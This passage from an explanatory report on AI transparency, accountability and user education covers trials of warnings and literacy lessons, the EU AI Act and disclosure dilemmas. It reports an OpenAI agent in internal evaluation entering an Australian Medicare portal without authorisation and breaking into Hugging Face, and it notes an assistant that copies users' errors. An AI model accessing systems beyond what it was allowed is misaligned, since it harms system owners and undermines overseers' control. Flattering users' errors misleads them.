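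The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how models work had no clear additional effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had also expected that effect. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

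The loss of trust depended partly on the task. People who saw the cards were less inclined than those who saw only the standard line to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and advice on living with a condition. They still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the cards would have protected people. Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test because, among people who saw only the standard line, those who understood language models less were more confident about when to rely on them. Losing some confidence might therefore have helped them.

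### The disappearing medical disclaimer

While researchers were testing better warnings, the simplest medical warning almost disappeared from models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They found explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

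The 2022 baseline is unreliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, even when an answer urged the patient to go to hospital. They also reached the models through the programming interface, which omits any notices on the companies' own websites. Still, the decline continued through three later years, each with several models, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain it.

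The old disclaimers were also poorly matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can quickly be fatal.

It is harder to say whether patients lost much, because Sharma and colleagues did not measure what patients do with or without a disclaimer. They tested models on medical images and found that the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. They consider this dangerous, because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor and a patient may overestimate it. A blanket disclaimer could do more harm as models improve, if it leads people to ignore good advice. But there is good reason to keep disclaimers for dangerous questions, since a needless visit to a doctor may take an afternoon, while a patient who wrongly stays at home may die. Sharma and colleagues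 also want disclaimers to vary with the seriousness of the case.

### Lessons have mixed results

Early experiments with lessons were encouraging. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, describe a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text significantly reduced over-reliance. The text warned people that the AI system did worse on data unlike its training data, which gave them some idea of when to be careful. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But Puppart and Aru say that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as a chatbot.

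Puppart and Aru ran a randomised trial with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other also read about how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, which took about three and a half minutes longer. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four recommendations were right and four were plausible but wrong.

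Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The trial was too small to rule out a useful fall in over-reliance, and a few minutes' reading is unlikely to teach anyone to find the flaw in a convincing mathematical argument.

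A longer and more practical lesson did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. They weren't told that half of these prompts left out important information.

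When pupils accepted one of the incomplete prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not. Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils. Scepticism without training could be harmful, since untrained pupils did worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Trained pupils did no worse when they replaced a good prompt.

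Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the trained pupils may already have been better at science. They also left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test session. The workshop did not clearly improve pupils' ability to tell good prompts from incomplete ones. It may mainly have made them more ready to act when they noticed a problem, which would still be useful.

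Lessons can also teach people which questions to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned 592 Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. Both lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, but did not affect their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. The Estonian lesson failed to produce this kind of discrimination. Telling risky questions from safer ones may be easier to learn, because a person can often recognise a risky question without knowing the answer. However, the trial measured what people intended to do, and some may act differently when they are worried late at night.

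Users who prompt skilfully still need to recognise mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When people began with a poor ranking, the assistant tended to copy their errors instead of correcting them. Training in prompt writing reduced the copying and improved the assistant's advice, but some errors remained. Everyone received some form of training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

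Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, point out that knowing the subject makes it easier to spot errors and omissions. Somebody who knows a lot about AI but nothing about medicine may still miss a wrong diagnosis. She can ask for original sources and the strongest arguments on each side, but may be unable to tell whether these precautions have worked. Germani and Spitale therefore think that more of the burden should fall on the system's design when users lack expertise, so developers cannot fairly leave all the checking to users.

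### What people who know more about AI do

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies comparing people by how much they already knew about AI. Those who knew less were generally more willing to use it. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. For every ten more questions a student answered correctly, willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale.

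Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI thought it less capable than better-informed people did, and feared it more. Overestimating AI therefore does not explain why they were keener to use it for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. They were also more likely to see AI as magical when it did such tasks. For other tasks, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

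These are correlations. Tully and colleagues measured what people knew and did not teach them anything, so it does not follow that a course would make anyone less willing to use AI. Even if it did, it would not necessarily protect them, because people who avoid AI also miss its correct answers.

Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people better judges of their own work with it. For *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers found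 the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 452 people, this time with a comparison group that did not use AI and payments that encouraged accurate self-assessment.

The correlation between AI literacy and overconfidence does not show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rate their own abilities, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what people knew. People who think highly of themselves in general would tend to claim both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the logic problems, which could produce the correlation even if knowledge had no effect.

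### Help built into the product

Built-in help has an advantage over a course because it can point to a particular answer while the user is deciding whether to accept it. Its effect depends heavily on its design. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect varied with the wording. When an AI system explained its suggestions, people trusted both the correct and the incorrect ones more. When it gave sources, people accepted more of the correct suggestions and fewer of the incorrect ones.

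Doctors in a more recent experiment responded to sources quite differently. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on medical cases, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by almost five to one. But the benefit of citations was lopsided:

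| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and the model was right: physician adopted the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and the model was wrong: physician resisted the advice | 92% | 35% |

The citations apparently made advice more convincing whether or not it was correct. The comparison may exaggerate their effect, because answers with and without a citation may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a reason not to assume that sources protect people just because people can check them. A citation helps a reader who opens it and sees that it does not support the claim, but a busy doctor may trust the claim simply because it has a citation.

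Expressions of uncertainty have a similar weakness. They help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If "I'm not sure" appears equally often with both, it is no more useful than a general warning.

Designers can also give users feedback that encourages them to think about how well they understand a task. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested such feedback with 704 people and reports that it reduced how much they handed over to the AI assistant. The feedback did not significantly improve their ability to predict their own test scores. People in every group underestimated their scores on average, unlike the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, so using AI does not always lead to overconfidence.

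### Who takes a developer's course?

Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer free online courses on using AI, many of them open to anyone. But a voluntary course mainly reaches people who have heard of it and have the time and interest to enrol. If Tully and colleagues are right, some of the keenest users know little about AI, and they may not sign up. Warnings and built-in help can reach those users even if they never take a course.

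Enrolments and certificates measure how many people a course reached, and a test of AI knowledge measures what they remember. None of these measures whether people rely on models more appropriately. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people played the part of a language model in training. They scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4), but did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising persuasion by AI. Self-ratings are weak evidence, however. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' opinions of their own abilities had almost no relationship to their performance. To find out whether its course works, a developer would have to give people a mixture of right and wrong answers and see which they accept, preferably after randomly assigning them to take the course or wait.

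What users are taught also matters. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an ordinary user has little idea what a model's score of 85% on a standard test means for her, and recommends simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform. A useful course would tell people where a particular model tends to fail. Developers have some reason to offer this, since disappointed customers leave, but they also have a reason not to. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies might benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI, and warn that AI could lose some of its appeal if explanations make it seem less magical.

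### What Article 4 requires

The EU's AI Act makes education a legal duty for some organisations. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes an amendment proposed in November 2025 that would have replaced this duty with encouragement.

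The final amendment kept the duty but weakened it. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that Article 4 does not require any particular outcome, and that in practice firms should document their training and awareness programmes. Deployers of high-risk systems still face stricter requirements for competence and training under Article 26(2).

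Under the old wording, a regulator had grounds to ask whether employees knew enough, while the new wording directs attention to what the firm did for them. A firm must still consider its employees' knowledge and experience and the setting in which they will use AI, so giving everyone the same slideshow may not be enough. The change is defensible because there is no agreed test of sufficient literacy, and the experiments above give little reason to think that a certificate would provide one. But it also lets a firm comply without finding out whether its training works.

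Governments have to help. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board, which advises on applying the Act, will develop recommendations and common objectives, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission already supports a repository of organisations' AI literacy practices, which it compiled from two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Firms can copy ideas from the repository, though they would learn more if it included evidence of what employees did differently afterwards.

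Neither version of Article 4 requires firms to educate the general public. A bank must support the AI literacy of the employees and contractors who run its chat assistant, and must consider its customers when it decides what to teach these workers, but it does not have to teach the customers themselves. Similarly, the developer of a chatbot must support the AI literacy of its own staff, but does not have to teach the millions of people who use the chatbot at home.

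## How do the principles depend on one another, and where do they conflict?

Transparency provides the information a forum needs to judge a developer, and people need some education to understand that information. Accountability adds consequences, and justice concerns whose complaints are heard. If one of these principles is missing, the others may achieve little. The principles can also conflict with one another and with safety, privacy and users' welfare. Specifying exactly who needs which information reduces many of these conflicts, but some remain.

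### How each principle relies on the others

Suppose a developer publishes test results showing that its model often misreads tenancy law when people ask in Polish. A housing charity that uses the model can send its Polish-speaking clients to a human adviser, provided somebody at the charity understands the results. If the charity ignores the results and a client loses her flat, she needs a court or an ombudsman that can make the charity explain itself and remedy the harm, and that takes a tenant with little English as seriously as it takes her landlord.

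User education, in turn, depends on transparency and accountability. Nobody can teach users where a model fails if its developer keeps the failures secret, and a firm that answers to nobody for its user training courses has little reason to find out whether they work. Accountability also supports transparency, since a developer has more reason to publish accurate results when someone can punish it for false ones.

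*Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, in practice people able and willing to question what a company shows them. Kozlakidis, Wootton and Mayrhofer (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, find the same problem in medicine. They call transparency the foundation of accountability and suggest that developers disclose where their training data came from and how uncertain the model's answers are. But they concede that this assumes high digital literacy in both patients and clinicians, and is not very practical while the technology changes so quickly. They would also let anyone involved, including a patient, trigger a review of a medical model or even temporarily suspend its use. Hospitals would need a way to handle false alarms, but few patients have any such power now.

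Accountability sometimes works with very little transparency. Air Canada lost its case even though it told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the EU's new product liability rules let a court treat a company's refusal to disclose evidence as a point against the company. A body with enforcement power can penalize secrecy, whereas someone who finds a gap in a system card can only complain about it.

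### Why disclosure often stops short of accountability

Many people who call for transparency assume that seeing inside a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it makes governing it possible. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten reasons why this assumption often fails.

One limit of transparency is that exposure changes behaviour only if the exposed party has something to lose. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, have so far resisted calls to be open. If bad conduct continues after it is exposed, people may just become more cynical. Developers of language models do face some pressure because customers can leave, but a score of 14 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index carries no penalty.

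Disclosure also tends to leave individuals to find the information, interpret it, compare it with what other companies publish and act on it. Fewer than a third of the users in Smith and colleagues' survey knew of system cards, so most never start. Companies can make the search harder by releasing too much. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper, so that anything incriminating is available but almost impossible to find. A very long system card can have the same effect, even if its writers mean well.

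Even experts with full access to a system may not understand what they see. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could inspect the whole system but still could not say precisely where the fault was. A system may also change while people are inspecting it.

Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the companies, staff, rules and users that together produce a system's effects, as well as its inner workings. For the housing charity, this would mean asking who chose the model, who read the test results and what clients could do about a mistake, as well as how the model handles Polish. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often disclosure fails. They also accept that disclosure can prompt further investigation, and several of their ten limits are faults in the audience or the forum. A developer therefore can't justify publishing nothing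 by saying that nobody would act on it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was training and evaluating the agent internally, without all the safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI said the agent did not reach individual patients' records.

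The Australian government learned of the breach three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
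| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials find out |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
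| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive appears before Australian lawmakers |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had documented the incident by day 54. It found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell the Australian government. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

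OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, so the message was not read until the daily check of the inbox. Services Australia may not have been well prepared to respond anyway. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an audit that found the agency's arrangements for managing such incidents only "partly effective". The national audit office (ANAO) recorded that the agency agreed to ten recommendations.

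The email was also more reassuring than OpenAI's later public statement. According to Information Age, the email said there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eighteen days later, the public statement, which Gibson reproduces, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but anyone who relied on the first account would have underestimated the breach, so there is good reason for a forum to be able to ask further questions.

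In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that it intended to "take accountability", partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. In Bovens's sense, a company cannot take accountability, because another party has to hold it to account. Lawmakers began to do so on 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before them to answer for the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

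The legal response has mostly concerned future incidents. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The planned regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is that agencies consider reforming the criminal law, and the review suggested an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

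OpenAI deserves some credit. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", but he also described its direct implications as minor. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports him saying that the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light. OpenAI also found the breach by searching its own records. If developers expect to be prosecuted for whatever they find, some may search less carefully. A penalty for late reporting avoids much of this problem, because a company that searches and reports promptly would not be penalised. The proposed criminal offence is more likely to discourage searching, though it would help that the offence covers only companies that neglected reasonable steps.

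Justice matters here too. A national government can summon an executive to explain himself and can threaten new laws. A small clinic whose website an agent had entered would have the same complaint but almost none of the power, unless a regulator took up its case.

### Openness and security

A report on weaknesses in a country's defences is useful to both the public and the country's enemies. In November, the Australian government released the recommendations of its rapid review but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government has since published the prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

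Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish the details of his submarine designs because he feared people would use them to commit murder at the bottom of the sea. In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar decision about a language model, Claude Mythos Preview. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

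Supporters of the restriction can point out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to repair them all, so a head start for defenders is valuable. If the company had released the model to everyone, it could have withdrawn access later, but it could not have undone the break-ins that had already happened.

Critics of such restrictions also have good arguments. When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, outsiders can't run their own tests to check whether the claim is accurate or just marketing. Epoch AI, a research group, had to rely on public evidence for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The company also chooses who gets early access, and it is less likely to choose a rural hospital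 than a large software firm.

Official advice in Australia plays down that last worry. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the government told its agencies they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected. The advisory itself, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warns that these models make known vulnerabilities and outdated systems more dangerous. This fits Epoch AI's finding, because if the models have improved most at exploiting flaws, repairing the known ones is the obvious defence. This advice is less useful to an organisation that has nobody to do the repairs.

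A company can restrict access to a model without restricting information about it. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public and still publish the model's test results, the company's concerns about it and who had access. The restriction can also be temporary. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

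### Teaching users and blaming them

User education and accountability usually support each other, but a company can also use its warnings to users as a defence. Once it has told people that its chatbot makes mistakes, it can argue that anyone who believed a mistake is at fault. Air Canada made a similar argument when it said that Jake Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website.

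Holding users responsible for a model's errors is sometimes fair. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and then stood by the cases when the other side could not find them. Checking a citation is a basic part of a lawyer's work and takes a few minutes. If the developer alone were responsible for such errors, professionals would have less reason to check anything, and developers might stop offering help with legal research.

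The argument is much weaker when the injured person is not the user who was educated. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host in Georgia sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzling money. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the product's warnings and the journalist's existing knowledge meant that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. The result seems right, since the journalist neither believed nor published the claim, and Walters admitted suffering no financial loss. But the warnings were addressed to the user, not to the person the false statement was about. If a more credulous user had passed the claim on to Walters's employer, it would be odd to dismiss Walters's complaint because that user had been warned.

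Kozlakidis and colleagues argue that users cannot independently check every claim and that developers cannot disclaim all liability. That leaves open how to divide responsibility between them, and American product law can help narrow the answer. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A manufacturer that could cheaply put a guard on a saw does not escape liability by printing "keep fingers away" on the handle. By the same reasoning, a developer that could cheaply stop its model from inventing drug doses should not be able to rely on a small-print warning.

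A lesson should shift responsibility to users only for mistakes that it equips them to catch. Short lessons and warnings often make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting wrong answers, so on present evidence most should shift very little responsibility. A company that wants to rely on its course in court could start by showing that people who took it accept fewer wrong answers.

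### Keeping records and protecting privacy

Moffatt won partly because he had a screenshot. Most people do not save their chatbot conversations, so when something goes wrong, the best evidence is often on the company's computers. The same records may include details of people's illnesses, debts and marital troubles.

A dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows how hard this can be. The New York Times and other news organisations had sued OpenAI for using their articles without permission. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and worried that people who had used it to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

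OpenAI reasonably objected that the order broke its promises to users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The news organisations could reply, also reasonably, that a company accused of wrongdoing should not be allowed to let evidence be deleted, and courts routinely require companies to keep relevant records. The order also treated users unequally. It did not affect OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu customers, so it left a bank's conversations protected but not those of someone using the free version to ask about a miscarriage.

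OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended in September 2025. The judge then ordered it to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. A sample is a sensible compromise, because estimating how often a model copies articles does not require every conversation. Removing names is not fully reliable protection, since people describe their jobs, towns and families in ways that a neighbour might recognise. A sample is also much less useful for a claim about one person. A woman who says that a chatbot gave her dangerous advice in March needs the record of that conversation, which the sample may not include.

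Users could resolve part of this conflict themselves if they could easily download a trustworthy copy of a conversation before deleting it. That would help the user, but not a third person harmed by the conversation. Testing for bias raises a similar difficulty because it requires collecting sensitive data.

### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

*Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2025) notes that ethical guidelines have generally held that users should know when they are interacting with an AI system. This seems to be the least controversial kind of transparency, but some people find comfort in a companion they know is a chatbot.

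California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company that runs it must clearly state that it is artificial. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The company must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and publish it. People harmed because a company broke these rules can sue.

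Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminding users that a chatbot is not human may do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot usually know what it is. Some confide in it because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip about them, so stressing the difference could even deepen their attachment. An isolated person who is reminded that their only source of support is not a person may feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst cases, this distress could contribute to thoughts of suicide.

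They drew on earlier research about loneliness and attachment and did not test the reminders themselves, so nobody yet knows how common these effects are. There are also reasons to keep the reminders. A 13-year-old may know that a chatbot is software and still lose sight of it after four hours of affectionate conversation. A reminder interrupts the conversation and gives her a chance to stop, whatever its wording. A court can also easily check whether a company issued reminders at a fixed interval. If the law let companies choose a suitable moment, a company that profits from long conversations might seldom find one, and looking for it would mean monitoring users' emotions more closely.

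A company owes people a notice that they are talking to a chatbot, whatever the notice's effects, because it prevents deception. Repeated reminders to someone who already knows this have to be justified by their effects, like any other health measure. SB 243 largely follows this distinction for adults, requiring a notice only where there is a risk of confusion. For minors, it requires reminders at set intervals, which may interrupt a child who is describing a traumatic experience. Researchers could compare different wordings and timings, or test a suggestion to call a friend against a statement about what the chatbot is. Until they do, the case for prompting a break is stronger than the case for the accompanying statement about what the chatbot is.

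### Four ways to settle a conflict

Suppose a model like Mythos Preview has found serious flaws in software that millions of people use. Its developer has to decide whether to release the model, its test results and the details of the flaws. Releasing all three would be more open, but security is a reason for caution.

One way to resolve conflicts between the principles is to rank them and follow the higher one. Laine and colleagues reviewed the literature on generative AI and found 17 principles, eleven from Jobin and colleagues' earlier review and six new ones, such as truthfulness and respect for intellectual property. They suggest separating the fundamental principles from those that are important but less crucial. A strict ranking of safety and transparency is unattractive in either order. If safety ranks first, the developer should withhold the model and its flaws, and perhaps the test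 results too, since almost any information could help an attacker a little. If transparency ranks first, the developer should publish everything, including instructions for breaking into unrepaired systems. A looser ranking does not help much either, because the core group in Jobin and colleagues' review contains transparency, avoiding harm, justice, responsibility and privacy, so most of the serious conflicts are between principles of the same rank.

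The developer could instead balance the considerations case by case, as Turilli and Floridi recommend for disclosure in general. It would probably publish the test results, which inform the public and give attackers little practical help, but withhold the details of a flaw until a fix was available. It might release the model later, with safeguards. These choices are reasonable, but a developer that weighs the considerations itself may overestimate the danger of publishing embarrassing information and underestimate the danger of releasing a very profitable model. Outsiders who see only the final decision cannot easily tell whether it has made either mistake.

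Beauchamp's method is to make the principle more specific until it settles the case. "Be open about security flaws" could become "Tell the software's maker at once, and publish the details after 90 days or once a repair is available". Security researchers have followed such rules for years, and Google's Project Zero team made the 90-day deadline well known. Everyone can see in advance what the rule requires and check afterwards whether the developer obeyed it. But somebody has to write the rule, and it may not suit new circumstances. Ninety days may be too short for a small team of volunteers that receives 200 reports from an AI system in one week, and too long if attackers have a model that can find the same flaws within days.

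The developer can also disclose different things to different audiences. Software makers would get the details of the flaws, selected defenders would get the model, and independent assessors would see the evidence behind the safety claims. The public would get the main test results and a statement of what the developer withheld and why. This is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also avoids what Ananny and Crawford consider a false choice between complete secrecy and total openness. They contrast WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden. WikiLeaks released a whole database of Afghan war records with only some redactions, while Snowden gave secret American files to journalists he trusted and let them decide what to publish.

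Its weakness is that the public has to trust the people who see more. Assessors may be unable to publish their most informative evidence because developers can redact it. The developer may also choose friendly audiences or leave out people with a good claim to be included. In a fair version, someone other than the developer would decide who qualifies, and those left out could appeal.

These methods work better together. Laine and colleagues also propose examining exactly how the principles in each conflicting pair, such as transparency and privacy, contradict each other, both technically and conceptually. They leave the details to future research, but this seems the most useful of their suggestions and the right place to start. In the security case, this examination shows that only some information is dangerous, mainly working details of unrepaired flaws. A narrow rule can cover that information,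 different audiences can receive different parts of it, and balancing can settle cases the rule doesn't cover. Ranking is then useful mostly for setting a few firm limits, such as never publishing a working attack on a hospital.

Laine and colleagues also want continuous monitoring, because developers keep updating their systems and people find new uses for them. A decision to withhold a model should therefore include a date for reconsidering it. A dangerous model may become harmless within months if its developers fix its problems and rival models can do the same things.

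Two principles that seem to conflict may be compatible. OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the breach privately in August without helping attackers, and the agency could have protected its portal a month sooner. The dispute over ChatGPT's logs was a real conflict, because the news organisations wanted conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and no decision about who could see them would have satisfied both groups.

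## How is a principle turned into a commitment that can be checked?

To turn a principle into a commitment that can be checked, somebody has to decide what the principle means in a particular setting, what an organisation must do about it, and what evidence would show that it had done so. No decision determines the next, and each leaves out part of the original principle. Some developers also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. These are harder to meet than promises about the company itself, because a developer has more control over its own conduct than over its model's behaviour.

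### From a value to a requirement

Engineers face much the same problem of specification that Beauchamp described in medicine. Van de Poel's *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013) offers them a values hierarchy with three levels. A value describes in general terms what is worth pursuing. A norm expresses what respecting that value means in a given context. A design requirement is specific enough to build to.

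Delft Design for Values (2018) notes that one example in his paper is housing for chickens. If the value is animal welfare, one norm might be that hens should have room to move, and a requirement might set a minimum area for each hen. European rules from 1999 set that minimum at 750 square centimetres in an "enriched" cage, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. A farmer can build cages to that size, and an inspector can check them with a tape measure. But a hen with that much space can still be ill or bullied by other hens.

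People also have to agree on what the value means. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls this conceptualisation and uses privacy in a health app to show how much it affects the design. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app has to ask users what they want to share and let them change their minds. If it means that information goes only where it is appropriate, the designers must build in rules that let a doctor, but not an employer, see medical data. An app could satisfy the second definition but violate the third if it sent a woman's records to her employer because she had clicked "agree".

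### From a requirement to evidence

Designers can work from a requirement, but an outsider also needs to know what to look at. *From Principles to Practice* (AI Ethics Impact Group, 2020) sets out the VCIO model, which stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Criteria define when a value is fulfilled or violated. Indicators are questions that help to show whether a criterion is met, and observables are the graded answers.

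One criterion for transparency is disclosure of the data's sources, and one of its indicators is "Is the data's origin documented?" The best answer is that all training and operating data is logged and each version tracked. The worst is that none of it is documented. The Group wanted to turn such answers into a label like the energy label on a fridge. According to the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart, each value would get a grade from A to G. The label's six values include transparency, accountability and justice, but not user education.

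The Group insists that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. Its example is a lake whose neighbours all want good water. People who drink from it want less phosphate than people who fish in it, so whoever sets the phosphate target also decides whose interests come first. The Group calls such choices "indicator politics".

Its own table for justice contains a choice of this kind. One indicator asks whether somebody has analysed the training data for bias, and the top answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Demographic parity means selecting the same share of each group. Equality of odds means selecting the same share of suitable people in each group, and the same share of unsuitable people. If *p* is the proportion of a group who are suitable, then

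share selected = p × (share of suitable people selected) + (1 − p) × (share of unsuitable people selected).

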